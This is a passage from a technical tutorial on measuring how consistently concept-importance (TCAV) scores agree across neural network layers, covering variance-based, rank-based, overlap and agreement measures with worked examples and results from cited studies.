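The three statistics can show different trends in the same data. Permanyer and colleagues applied them to differences between countries in hepatitis B immunisation from 1990 to 2012, when average coverage rose from near zero to about 90%. Inequality fell throughout as measured by the CV, rose and then fell as measured by the SD, and stayed level before declining as measured by the square root of the normalised variance. Much of the change in the CV and SD came from the rise in average coverage.

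With few layers, the variance may be unable to reach the bound $m(1-m)$, so one has to choose between dividing by the bound and dividing by the exact maximum. For four scores with a mean of 0.85, the bound is 0.1275, but the largest possible variance is 0.0675. Dividing by the exact maximum gives "striped" a square-root value of 0.19 instead of 0.14. The exact maximum is fairer if all the concepts have scores at the same four layers. The bound is better for comparing networks of different depth, because the result does not change if every score appears twice.

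Not everyone will accept that all cases of maximum spread are equally bad. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 have a normalised variance of 1, and so do scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Permanyer and colleagues defend this for inequality because in both cases no further transfer from a poorer to a richer person is possible, so both are as unequal as they can be. The argument is less convincing for layers, because three out of four agree in the first case and only two in the second, and an analyst may reasonably care about the difference. The SD reflects this difference, with values of 0.43 for the first case and 0.50 for the second.

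The normalised variance is also unreliable for scores very close to 0 or 1, because it divides one tiny number by another. The Captum scores of 0.98, 1.00 and 0.98 differ by only one zebra image in 50 and have an SD of only 0.009, but the square root of their normalised variance is 0.08, more than half the value for "striped" in the example table. In the tutorial's other comparison, "striped" scored 1.00 at every layer, so the formula gives zero divided by zero.

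Near the middle of the scale, the normalised variance can instead understate inconsistency. The divisor $m(1-m)$ is largest when the mean is 0.5, where a small change can also move a score across the null score. A concept that alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 has a normalised variance of 0.01, half that of "striped", even though its score crosses the null score from each layer to the next.

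## Rank-based measures and rank reversals

The SD and similar measures are computed separately for each concept. An analyst who wants to know which concepts matter most for "zebra" may care less about the exact scores than about whether the concepts rank in the same order at every layer. A rank reversal is a pair of concepts whose order differs between two layers. Rank-based measures summarise how many reversals there are, or how near the top of the list they occur.

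In the example table, layers 1 and 2 give the same order from highest to lowest score: "striped", "zigzagged", "blotchy", "dotted". The only reversal in layers 3 and 4 is that "blotchy" scores higher than "zigzagged".

### Comparing two layers

Kendall's tau counts pairs. A set of $N$ concepts contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair either has the same order at both layers or is reversed:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{reversed pairs}}{N(N-1)/2}$$

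Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Layers 1 and 3 rank five of the six concept pairs in the same order, so tau is $(5-1)/6=0.667$.

The share of reversed pairs is easier to interpret. As *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes, it equals $(1-\tau)/2$, which is one sixth here. The formula holds only when no concepts are tied.

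Spearman's correlation uses the distance each concept moves in the ranking. If $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of concept $i$ at the two layers, then without ties

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

"Zigzagged" and "blotchy" each move by one place between layers 1 and 3, so the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and Spearman's correlation is $1-12/60=0.8$. Spearman's correlation is often higher than tau for the same data, so the two are not interchangeable.

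Spearman's correlation squares the differences in rank, so it penalises one long move more than several short ones. Suppose that the first and second of four concepts swap places, and so do the third and fourth. Two pairs are reversed, tau is 0.333 and Spearman's correlation is 0.6. If the third concept instead moves to first place, two pairs are again reversed and tau is still 0.333, but Spearman's correlation is 0.4. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) prefer tau for comparing individual explanations because it is more sensitive to local swaps, and use Spearman's correlation for overall trends.

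They rank the features of a data table by importance, add noise to the input, and rank the features again. They call an explanation stable if tau is at least 0.7, which allows 15% of pairs to be reversed. With the 11 features of their wine data, that means up to 8 of the 55 pairs. With four concepts, tau has no possible values between 0.667 and 1, so a single swap would fail the same threshold. A cut-off from a study with many features is therefore unsuitable for a handful of concepts.

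Tied scores need a correction. TCAV scores are counts divided by the number of class inputs, so exact ties are common, especially at 0 and 1. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) gives the usual version of tau for this case:

$$\tau_b=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{reversed pairs}}{\sqrt{(P-t_1)(P-t_2)}}$$

Here $P$ is the total number of pairs, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the numbers of tied pairs at the two layers. Suppose that a layer with only a linear step after it gives "striped" and "blotchy" a score of 1 and the other two concepts a score of 0. Four pairs have the same order as at layer 3, none is reversed, and two are tied at the new layer. The corrected tau is $4/\sqrt{6\cdot 4}=0.816$. The value is below 1 because of these ties, so applying $(1-\tau)/2$ would wrongly give 9% as the share of reversed pairs. If all the concepts are tied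 at one layer, tau is undefined.

### Comparing all the layers at once

Kendall's W extends the comparison to any number of layers. For $n$ layers and $N$ concepts, let $R_i$ be the sum of the ranks of concept $i$ over the layers and $\bar R$ the average of these sums. Without ties,

$$W=\frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{n^2(N^3-N)}$$

If the layers agree, some concepts get low ranks in every layer and others get high ranks, so the sums spread out, whereas if they disagree, each concept gets a mix of low and high ranks and the sums are similar. In the example table, the sums are 4 for "striped", 10 for both "zigzagged" and "blotchy", and 16 for "dotted". The squared differences from the average of 10 add up to 72, so $W=12\cdot 72/(16\cdot 60)=0.9$.

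W lies between 0 and 1, but 0 does not mean unrelated orders. It is tied to the mean Spearman correlation over all pairs of layers:

$$\bar\rho=\frac{nW-1}{n-1}$$

For the example, this gives $(4\cdot 0.9-1)/3=0.867$. Averaging the correlations of the six pairs of layers gives the same figure, since two pairs have a correlation of 1 and four have 0.8. When the orders are unrelated, the mean correlation averages 0 and W averages $1/n$, which is 0.5 for two layers and 0.1 for ten. The mean correlation is therefore safer for comparing networks with different numbers of scored layers.

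### Agreement at the top of the list

Often only the most important concepts matter to the person reading an explanation. Top-$k$ overlap compares the sets of the $k$ highest-ranked concepts, $A$ and $B$, at two layers. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of concepts in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For layers 1 and 3, the top two concepts are "striped" and "zigzagged" at one layer and "striped" and "blotchy" at the other. The two sets share one of three distinct concepts, so $J=0.333$. For the top one or the top three, $J=1$. The index depends on whether a reversal crosses the top-$k$ cutoff, so a single value of $k$ can make the layers look more or less consistent than they are.

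Rank-biased overlap avoids a sharp cut by averaging the overlap over every depth, with more weight on the top of the list. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use this version:

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{N}p^{k-1}A_k+p^N A_N,\qquad p=1-\frac1N$$

where $A_k$ is the share of the top $k$ concepts that the two lists have in common. For four concepts, $p$ is 0.75. A swap between first and second place gives 0.75, a swap between second and third gives 0.906, and a swap between third and fourth gives 0.953. Tau is 0.667 in all three cases.

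Ranking concepts by TCAV score puts those that favour the class most at the top. "Dotted" comes last at every layer, although its effect is as strong as that of "striped". A top-weighted measure would therefore give little weight to a change in one of the strongest effects. Sorting concepts by the distance of their scores from the null score would bring "dotted" to the top, but such a ranking ignores direction.

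### What an order leaves out

Rank measures depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't change under any rescaling that preserves it. This is useful when the scale differs between layers for reasons unrelated to the concepts. If noisier CAVs pulled every score at layer 4 halfway towards 0.5, "striped" would fall from 0.80 to 0.65 and "dotted" would rise from 0.20 to 0.35. This would change the SDs but not tau, Spearman's correlation or W.

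The same property can hide a serious disagreement. Halving every score in layer 4 gives 0.40 for "striped", 0.35 for "blotchy", 0.25 for "zigzagged" and 0.10 for "dotted". The order does not change, so W is still 0.9. But if the null score is still 0.5, every concept, including "striped", now counts against "zebra". The SD of "striped", however, rises from 0.05 to 0.21.

Ranking by distance from the null score hides even more, because absolute values don't show that "blotchy" changes direction. All four layers of the original table would then have the same ranking. Hwang et al. and Mikriukov et al. both rank features by the absolute size of their scores, so their rank measures cannot detect a change of sign.

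Rank-based measures can also overstate small changes in scores. Suppose that four concepts score 0.86, 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80 at one layer and the same values in the opposite order at another. Tau is −1, its lowest possible value, even though no score has changed by more than 0.06, or three zebra images in 50. Tau gives a reversal between scores of 0.9 and 0.1 the same weight as one between 0.82 and 0.80.

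### The choice of concepts and agreement by chance

A rank measure depends on which concepts the analyst tests, whereas a concept's SD does not depend on the other concepts. Layers 1 and 3 would have a tau of 1 without "blotchy", and −1 with only "blotchy" and "zigzagged". Adding six concepts that always come last, in the same order, would raise tau from 0.667 to 0.956, because only one of the 45 pairs would then be reversed. An analyst can make a method look consistent by including concepts that are obviously irrelevant to the class, or inconsistent by including several that are nearly interchangeable.

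The treatment of near-duplicate features can change which method looks best. *MCIR* (2026) compares the 30 most important features that several explanation methods select from subsamples of the data. At the smallest subsample size, 20%, the method it proposes had a Jaccard index of 0.585, compared with 0.674 for HSIC. When strongly correlated features were treated as equivalent, the proposed method's score rose to 0.641, the highest under that comparison. Neither result is the correct one in general. A swap between two concepts such as "striped" and "banded" is harmless if they are interchangeable for the analyst's purpose, but a correlation between them does not show that the network uses them in the same way.

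Rankings of only a few concepts can also easily agree by chance. Four concepts have 24 possible orders. Compared with a fixed order, one has no reversed pairs and three have exactly one, so 4 of the 24, or 17%, give a tau of at least 0.667. The agreement between layers 1 and 3 is therefore weak evidence that their orders are related. Even identical orders would occur by chance 1 time in 24.

Using all four layers gives stronger evidence. If each layer ordered the concepts independently and at random, W would reach 0.9 in only 22 of 13,824 equally likely cases, about 0.16%. However, the layers of one network are not independent, so the hypothesis of random orders is easy to reject.

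For top-$k$ overlap, the chance level is above zero and depends on the number of concepts. Two random sets of $k$ concepts out of $N$ share $k^2/N$ concepts on average. Putting that average into the Jaccard formula gives $k/(2N-k)$. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automated descriptions of network features, uses this value as its chance level. It is slightly too low, because the Jaccard index rises increasingly fast as the overlap grows. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) instead calculates the chance level from the exact probability of each possible overlap, for sets of ten attention heads (components of a language model).

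The difference is small for large pools and noticeable for small ones. According to *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026), a study of models that read DNA, the chance level is only 0.020 for the top 20 of 512 positions. For the top two of four concepts, the approximation gives 0.333. The exact probabilities are 1/6 for no shared concept, 4/6 for one and 1/6 for two, so the average is

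$$\tfrac46\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac16\cdot 1=0.389$$

Layers 1 and 3 have a top-two overlap of 0.333, slightly worse than chance, even though five of their six pairs agree.

*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to subtract the chance level and rescale:

$$J_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{J-J_{\text{chance}}}{1-J_{\text{chance}}}$$

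The result is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. In the example, it is −0.09. The correction can change conclusions when the items being compared have different chance levels. In the DNA study, the chance of locating a binding site varied 3.6-fold across 268 proteins because binding sites vary in length. After correction, a protein that had looked like a failure had the second-highest score.

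### Small changes in scores, large changes in rank

Hwang and colleagues show how much a distance measure and a rank measure can diverge on the same explanations. They studied SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features. To estimate a feature's contribution, SHAP replaces the values of features it treats as absent with values from a background sample, so a different sample gives a somewhat different explanation. For each input, they ran SHAP five times, usually with 100 background rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They measured stability between runs, but the same divergence can arise between layers.

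One of their data sets, Give Me Some Credit, describes borrowers with ten features. The Euclidean distance between explanations exceeded a baseline in 0% of comparisons, after rounding, across five types of model and three ways of sampling the background. When the explanations were compared by top-three overlap instead, between 10% and 65% of comparisons exceeded the baseline.

The two baselines are not equally strict. For the distance, the researchers imagined two explanations that each divide a total importance of $T$ among $N$ features at random. The $r$ leading features receive an average share $\rho$ of the total, and $\kappa$ describes how closely the random divisions cluster around that average. The expected squared distance is

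$$\frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{r}-\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{N-r}\right)$$

They set $T$ to 0.4 and $r$ to a third of the features, rounded down, tried a range of values for $\rho$ and $\kappa$, and used the smallest resulting distance as the threshold. For ten features, the threshold is about 0.125. A rerun would have to shift 0.088 of importance from one feature to another to reach it, which is more than a fifth of the total importance. Actual differences were far smaller. Explanations computed with random background samples were on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from one computed with the full training data.

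For the rank measures, the researchers used the Mallows model to generate pairs of random rankings around a shared order. In this model, each additional reversed pair of features multiplies a ranking's probability by a constant below 1, for which they tried 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The threshold is again the smallest average distance. For two top-three sets, one minus the Jaccard index can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Because the threshold is below 0.5, a single replaced feature exceeds it, so the figure of 10% to 65% is the share of comparisons in which the top-three sets differed at all.

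Part of the contrast thus comes from comparing a lenient threshold with a strict one. The rest is real, but the two results are compatible. For example, if four features have importances of 0.060, 0.050, 0.041 and 0.040, moving 0.001 from the third to the fourth changes the top three, yet the distance between the old and new scores is only 0.0014. The researchers suggest that many explanations have similarly small gaps between neighbouring features, although they did not measure these gaps directly.

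With a neural network called FT-Transformer and random background samples, even the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons on the same data. On two smaller data sets, it differed in 4.4% and 5.9% of comparisons. Raising the background sample from 100 to 1,600 rows cut the share of changed top-three sets from 49% to 19%, so much of the disagreement was estimation noise that rank measures amplified.

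A more stable ranking is not necessarily closer to the intended one. Summarising the background data by cluster centres greatly reduced the variation between runs, but on the credit data the top three differed from those based on the full background in 78% to 90% of cases. With cluster centres, the method consistently estimated a different quantity from the original one.

The rank measure is relevant to a bank customer who receives only the three main reasons for a refusal. An analyst asking whether the model's behaviour has changed may find the distance more relevant, since a swap between scores of 0.041 and 0.040 hardly matters. In a TCAV study, the score gaps behind each reversal show whether it is a minor swap of this kind or a larger change.

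### Neighbouring and distant layers

Overlap measures also apply to the internal parts of a network. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used the Jaccard index to compare how the language model Gemma-2-2B builds up a concept at adjacent layers. They studied toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations of negative examples from those of positive examples to get a direction much like a CAV. They then built an attribution graph, a map of the internal features that contribute to how strongly a prompt's activations point in that direction.

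For the same prompt, graphs at adjacent layers overlapped little in the early layers, but from somewhere between layers 8 and 12 onwards their Jaccard index was about 0.9. The researchers interpret this as a circuit that forms early and then persists. Their plot shows only one representative prompt per concept, so it gives little evidence of how much the pattern varies.

The way the graphs are built also favours high overlap. A graph at one layer can include features from all earlier layers, so graphs at neighbouring layers share most of their candidate features. If every layer added the same number of features and none dropped out, the overlap between each graph and the previous one would be 0.5 at the second layer, 0.89 at the ninth and 0.92 at the thirteenth, because each new layer would be a smaller part of the whole. The real graphs keep only the features that together explain 80% of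 the effect, but this calculation is a better baseline than the overlap of random sets.

Neighbouring layers can overlap heavily even when distant layers share little, because small changes can accumulate. For example, if each graph has 19 features and each layer replaces one original feature with a new one, adjacent graphs share 18 of their 20 distinct features, so the index is 0.9 at every step. Graphs ten layers apart share 9 of 29, or 0.31, and graphs 17 layers apart share 2 of 36, or 0.06. In the example table, tau averages 0.889 over the three adjacent pairs of layers and 0.667 over the other three. Unlike an average over neighbours, a table of all pairs shows whether disagreement grows with distance.

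These results are compatible with the observation in *ICON decomposition* that importance scores often disagree even between adjacent layers, because the graphs describe how the model encodes a concept, whereas TCAV scores describe how the concept affects the output. Palit and colleagues found that one can change without the other. When they removed the features that appeared in the graph for toxicity but not in the graph for the next word, the toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the model's next word never changed.

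### Real reversals and near ties

Whether a reversal is worth reporting depends on the gap between the two scores relative to their run-to-run variation. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run an explanation method many times and compare the whole distribution of each feature's scores. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the distributions for two features, their separation is

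$$\delta=1-\frac{\int\min(f_1(x),f_2(x))\,dx}{\int\max(f_1(x),f_2(x))\,dx}$$

This is one minus the Jaccard index, with areas under curves in place of counts. It is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $\Delta$ apart, it simplifies to

$$\delta=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

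where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The researchers require a separation of at least 0.9, which means that the averages must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

Suppose that the scores in the example table are averages over many runs, and that single runs have a standard deviation of 0.05. For "zigzagged" and "blotchy", the results are:

| Layer | Higher concept | Gap | Separation |
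|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zigzagged | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 2 | zigzagged | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 3 | blotchy | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 4 | blotchy | 0.20 | 0.98 |

A reversal is clear only if the concepts are well separated at both layers, in opposite orders. Layers 1 and 4 meet this condition, but layers 2 and 3 do not, so the method would treat their reversal as a near tie. With a standard deviation of 0.1, none of the layers would meet the condition.

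The threshold of 0.9 is strict. If the runs for the two concepts are independent, a single run at layer 2 would put them in the right order about 92% of the time. Separation describes single runs, so averaging more of them does not increase it. Averages over 30 runs at layer 2 would differ by nearly eight standard errors, leaving little doubt about which concept has the higher mean. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tests the order of pairs of features by their means, assuming that their estimates are independent. An analyst needs a test of this kind when reporting averages and the separation when reporting a single run.

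Conti and colleagues also measure how far down a ranking the order can be trusted. They call a ranking $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that are all well separated from one another. At layer 2, with a standard deviation of 0.05, $k=2$ because "striped" and "zigzagged" are well separated. This does not mean they are reliably the top two, because "zigzagged" is not well separated from "blotchy" in third place.

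A variant of the method solves this problem by comparing every feature inside the top group with every feature outside it. At layer 2, the top-one and top-three groups pass this test, but the top-two group fails. The researchers found the same kind of pattern in real data. They used LIME, another method based on random sampling, to explain a model of customer departures. The top six features formed a separate group for about 60% of the customers, but the top four did so for only about 30%. Choosing $k$ at a natural gap avoids many of the arbitrary changes that top-$k$ overlap would otherwise record.

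Adding features makes them harder to rank reliably. When the researchers placed more features in a fixed range of importance, from 0 to 0.4, the average gap between features shrank and $k$-stability fell. A long list of concepts of similar importance will therefore produce reversals even if the method is no noisier.

The separation measure has its own weakness when one score is much noisier than the other. Two concepts with the same average but a tenfold difference in standard deviation have a separation of 0.89, almost enough to pass, although neither ranks above the other. Counting the runs in which each concept scores higher shows the tie, because each would score higher in about half of them.

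## Agreement on direction and agreement with a reference layer

Two layers can rank the concepts identically even when a concept counts for the class at one layer and against it at the other. Two measures designed for TCAV scores compare layers more directly. Nicolson and colleagues count how many layers give a concept a score on the same side of the null score, while Aslam and colleagues measure how far a layer's scores are from those at a reference layer near the output.

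### The layer consistency score

Let $p$ be the share of layers at which a concept's score is above the null score for that layer. The layer consistency score is

$$S=|2p-1|$$

The consistency score $S$ equals 1 if every layer is on the same side of the null score and 0 if the layers split evenly. In the example table, $p$ is 1 for "striped" and 0 for "dotted", so both have a consistency score of 1. "Blotchy" is above the null score at two of the four layers, so its consistency score is 0. Reversing a concept changes $p$ to $1-p$ but leaves $S$ unchanged, so this measure doesn't have the asymmetry of the coefficient of variation.

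The formula gives "zigzagged" a consistency score of 1, as if all four layers agreed that the concept counts against "zebra", because its score equals the null score at every layer and so is never above it. With real data, noise would put each layer's score slightly above or below 0.5, independently and with equal probability, which for four layers gives an average consistency score of 0.375. Both figures are meaningless, since there is no direction to agree on. Nicolson and colleagues therefore count only the layers where the concept's score differs significantly from the null score, which leaves "zigzagged" without a consistency score.

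They trained 30 CAVs for each concept and layer. On a simple version of Elements, their synthetic data set, they scored 10 concepts for 69 classes, and the mean consistency score was 0.841. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they scored 16 concepts for 6 classes at eight late layers, and the mean was 0.868. A consistency score of $S$ means that a share $(1+S)/2$ of the significant layers is on the majority side, so on average about 92% of the significant layers agreed on Elements and 93% on ImageNet.

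Despite these averages, the layers disagreed strongly on some concept–class pairs. The consistency score was exactly 0 for 5.5% of pairs on Elements and 2.1% on ImageNet, and 0.5 or less for 23% on Elements and 14% on ImageNet. A score of 0.5 means that one layer in four contradicts the others.

Because insignificant layers are left out, the consistency score expected by chance depends on how many layers are significant. With one significant layer, the score is always 1. If the directions were random, it would average 0.5 for two or three significant layers, 0.375 for four and 0.27 for eight. A mean over many concepts therefore mixes scores with different chance levels. The number of significant layers varied in the ImageNet test. Seven of the 96 pairs scored below 0.2, and two of those scored exactly 0. With at most eight layers, the other five must have had seven significant layers whose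 directions split four to three, which gives 0.143.

Excluding layers without significant scores also hides disagreement about whether a concept matters. Nicolson and colleagues present the ResNet-50 scores of "striped" for "tiger" and "leopard" as inconsistent because only one late layer showed an effect. But if that layer is the only significant one, their measure gives a perfect consistency score of 1. Reporting the number of significant layers alongside the consistency score would reveal such cases.

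### A reversal between adjacent layers

The measure does detect disagreements like the reversal of "cross" for the class "solid red squares". This reversal occurred between the fourth and fifth of the Elements network's six convolutional layers, although the network had a validation accuracy of 99.98%.

Because Elements is synthetic, we can work out which direction makes sense. Each image contains four objects, and in the example images for "cross" all four are crosses, so none can be a red square. The researchers argue, for another class called "striped triangles", that concepts outside the class definition should have a negative effect or none. By the same reasoning, the negative score for "cross" at the fifth layer is plausible and the positive score at the fourth is misleading.

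Concept-detection accuracy was above 93% at both layers, so it would not have identified the misleading one. It did not help in the melanoma classifier either, where the two layers that disagreed about "ruler" differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. Real photographs usually have no known answer to check against, so an analyst can infer from a low consistency score that some layer is misleading or that the concept's role changes between layers, but cannot tell which.

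### What counting sides leaves out

The layer consistency score does not depend on how far each layer's score is from the null score. Significant scores of 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.95 have a consistency score of 1, although their SD is 0.17. Significant scores of 0.48, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.52 have a consistency score of 0, although their SD is 0.02.

The second case depends on how many CAVs the analyst trains. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, both for the concept and for random CAVs. With 30 runs of each, a mean score has to differ from the null score by about 0.07 to be significant at the 1% level that Nicolson and colleagues use. With 300 runs of each, a difference of about 0.02 is enough. More runs bring nearly neutral layers into the count, so they can lower the consistency score even though the network has not changed.

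Taking the absolute value also removes the direction. Reporting $2p-1$ instead would be just as short and would keep the direction, giving +1 for "striped" and −1 for "dotted".

### Agreement at every threshold

Aslam and colleagues wanted to know whether an analyst could replace the scores at several late layers with a single low-compute score from the penultimate layer, just before the final linear step. To find out, they needed a measure of how closely two layers' scores match.

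They first count two layers as agreeing about a concept if both scores are above a threshold $\alpha$ or neither is. The result depends on the threshold. For example, "blotchy" scores 0.30 at layer 1 and 0.70 at layer 4, so the layers disagree at $\alpha=0.5$ but agree at 0.2 and at 0.8. They therefore average agreement over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

Take two scores $s$ and $t$. Both are above the threshold when $\alpha$ is below the smaller score, and neither is when $\alpha$ is at or above the larger one. The total length of these two ranges is

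$$\min(s,t)+\bigl(1-\max(s,t)\bigr)=1-|s-t|$$

The layers disagree only for thresholds between the two scores, and that gap has length $|s-t|$. Averaging over $N$ concepts gives the agreement score between a layer $l$ and a reference layer $r$:

$$A(l,r)=1-\frac1N\sum_{c=1}^{N}|s_{c,l}-s_{c,r}|$$

The agreement score between two layers is one minus the mean absolute difference between their concept-importance scores. Between layers 1 and 4 of the example table, the scores differ by 0.10 for "striped", 0.10 for "dotted", 0 for "zigzagged" and 0.40 for "blotchy". The mean difference is 0.15, so the agreement score is 0.85.

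All thresholds have equal weight, so crossing the null score lowers agreement no more than any other change of the same size. Layers 2 and 3 both have an agreement of 0.925 with layer 4. At layer 2, the whole difference comes from "blotchy", which changes direction between 0.40 and 0.70. At layer 3, three concepts differ from layer 4 by 0.10 each, and none changes direction. An analyst interested in direction would prefer layer 3, but the agreement score does not distinguish the two.

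Comparing every layer with one reference layer still gives some information about the other pairs of layers. The mean absolute difference obeys the triangle inequality, so two layers cannot differ from each other by more than the sum of their differences from the reference. Layers 2 and 3 each differ from layer 4 by 0.075, so they can differ from each other by at most 0.15. They actually differ by 0.10. Low agreement with the reference is less informative, because two layers can both differ greatly from it and still have identical scores.

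Aslam and colleagues treat values above 0.75 as strong agreement, which is a lenient standard. If scores at each layer were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scores of two unrelated layers would differ by a third on average, giving an agreement of about 0.67. If 90% of the scores at each layer were 1 and the rest were 0, unrelated layers would have an average agreement of 0.82.

### Why the reference layer gives only 0 or 1

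For image networks, the reference is the average pooling layer. It averages each feature over all positions in the image, and only a linear step separates it from the logits. If $w$ holds a class's weights in that step, the derivative along a CAV $v$ is $w\cdot v$ for every input, so any single CAV scores exactly 0 or 1, including one trained on random images. The null score can still be about 0.5 at such a layer, but only because roughly half the random CAVs score 1 and the rest score 0.

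For example, Aslam and colleagues tested "necktie" for people without blonde hair, using 30 CAVs at each layer. At the last convolutional block of Inception V3, the support vector machine (SVM) gave a mean score of 0.533 and an SD of 0.507. Sixteen scores of 1 and fourteen of 0 produce exactly these figures. At the last block of ResNet-50, the mean of 0.967 and SD of 0.183 match 29 scores of 1 and one of 0. In both networks, only pooling and a linear step follow the block, and pooling is also linear. The 0.533 is therefore the share of CAVs that scored 1, rather than a share of people.

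Since $w\cdot v$ is the same for all inputs, *E-TCAV* computes one dot product instead of running every image of the class through the network. This saved between 13% and 32% of the computing time in the reported timings. For the same reason, however, a score at the reference layer cannot show that a concept matters to some members of a class and not to others.

The same property affects the agreement score. If a concept scores 1 at the reference layer and $s$ at an earlier layer, the agreement is $1-|s-1|=s$, the earlier layer's own score. Suppose a concept truly raises the logit for 70% of the inputs at an earlier layer, and every run gives 0.7. The measured disagreement is then 0.3, although both scores may be correct. Agreement with such a reference is highest when the earlier scores are also at the ends of the scale.

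### Two ways to estimate the concept's direction

How well layers agree also depends on the linear classifier behind the CAV. Aslam and colleagues compare the usual SVM with SignalCAV, which comes from Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, where it is called a pattern-based CAV. It is the covariance between the activations and the concept label, divided by the variance of the label. With labels of 1 for concept examples and 0 for the others, this reduces to a difference of two averages. If a share $q$ of the examples shows the concept, and the average activations are $\mu_+$ with the concept and $\mu_-$ without it, then

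$$v_{\text{signal}}=\frac{q(1-q)(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{q(1-q)}=\mu_+-\mu_-$$

An SVM finds the direction that best separates the two sets, which can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. For example, in a layer with two activations, a concept might add 1 to the first while an unrelated feature adds the same random amount to both. Subtracting the second activation from the first removes the noise and separates the sets perfectly, so a classifier would tend towards the direction $(1,-1)$, although the concept moves the activations along $(1,0)$. If the logit is $a_1+2a_2$, its derivative is $+1$ along the concept's direction and $-1$ along the classifier's, so using the classifier's direction changes the TCAV score from 1 to 0.

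Pahde and colleagues found this kind of divergence in trained networks. They inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and treated the resulting change in activations as the true concept direction. Across the 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, another image classifier, SignalCAV was closer to that direction than the SVM, although the SVM separated the two sets better. High concept-detection accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a good direction. But this test somewhat favours SignalCAV, because the average change from adding a concept is also a difference of averages.

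Their test on synthetic pictures of birds is fairer. Only one body part identified each class and the others varied at random, so an accurate network had to use that part, and the part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. SignalCAV gave the largest possible distance from 0.5, which is also 0.5, for VGG16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. The SVM and the other separating classifiers did so only for ResNet-18.

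*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a CAV that points from the average of all the examples to the average of the concept examples, which is the same direction as SignalCAV. The paper shows that an SVM also finds this direction if the concept and non-concept examples both follow normal distributions with equal noise in every direction, and if nearly all the examples help to determine the SVM's boundary. The last condition is common in layers with far more activations than examples. The two-activation example violates the equal-noise condition.

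In very large layers, most of the examples determine the SVM's boundary. Correlated noise may therefore be a more important cause of the SVM's instability than the one Aslam and colleagues give, which is that the boundary depends on the few examples nearest to it. Their data do show that the choice of method matters. In Inception V3, the SVM's mean score for "necktie" rose from 0.533 at the last convolutional block to 1.000 at the pooling layer. The network only averages over positions between these two layers, so the difference must come from how the SVM estimated the direction.

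### Results by network and data set

Aslam and colleagues compared five late layers of each image network with its pooling layer on four data sets: CelebA (celebrity faces), ISIC (skin lesions), SCDB (synthetic shapes) and ImageNet. The table shows the average agreement across the five layers, with SignalCAV first and the SVM second.

| Network | CelebA | ISIC | SCDB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
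| Inception V3 | 1.00 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.74 | 0.62 / 0.58 | 0.77 / 0.83 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.73 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.93 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.83 |

SignalCAV had higher agreement than the SVM in 41 of the 60 individual comparisons and lower agreement in 17, with two ties. With SignalCAV, 45 of the 60 values were above 0.75, compared with 35 for the SVM. SignalCAV's scores also varied less between runs in 11 of the 13 combinations of network and data set, including one text model.

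The text model was RoBERTa, which the researchers trained to recognise toxic Wikipedia comments. Agreement was 1.000 at all five layers with SignalCAV, but ranged from 0.44 to 0.70 with the SVM.

The general pattern has important exceptions. On ImageNet, the SVM had the higher agreement in 9 of 15 comparisons. For DenseNet-121 on CelebA, agreement rises and falls from layer to layer. The individual values are below, starting with the layer nearest the reference:

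| Layer | ResNet-50, ImageNet: SignalCAV | SVM | DenseNet-121, CelebA: SignalCAV | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nearest | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.200 | 0.515 |
| second | 0.662 | 0.932 | 0.999 | 0.711 |
| third | 0.631 | 0.795 | 0.964 | 0.844 |
| fourth | 0.352 | 0.540 | 0.529 | 0.755 |
| fifth | 0.244 | 0.443 | 1.000 | 0.788 |

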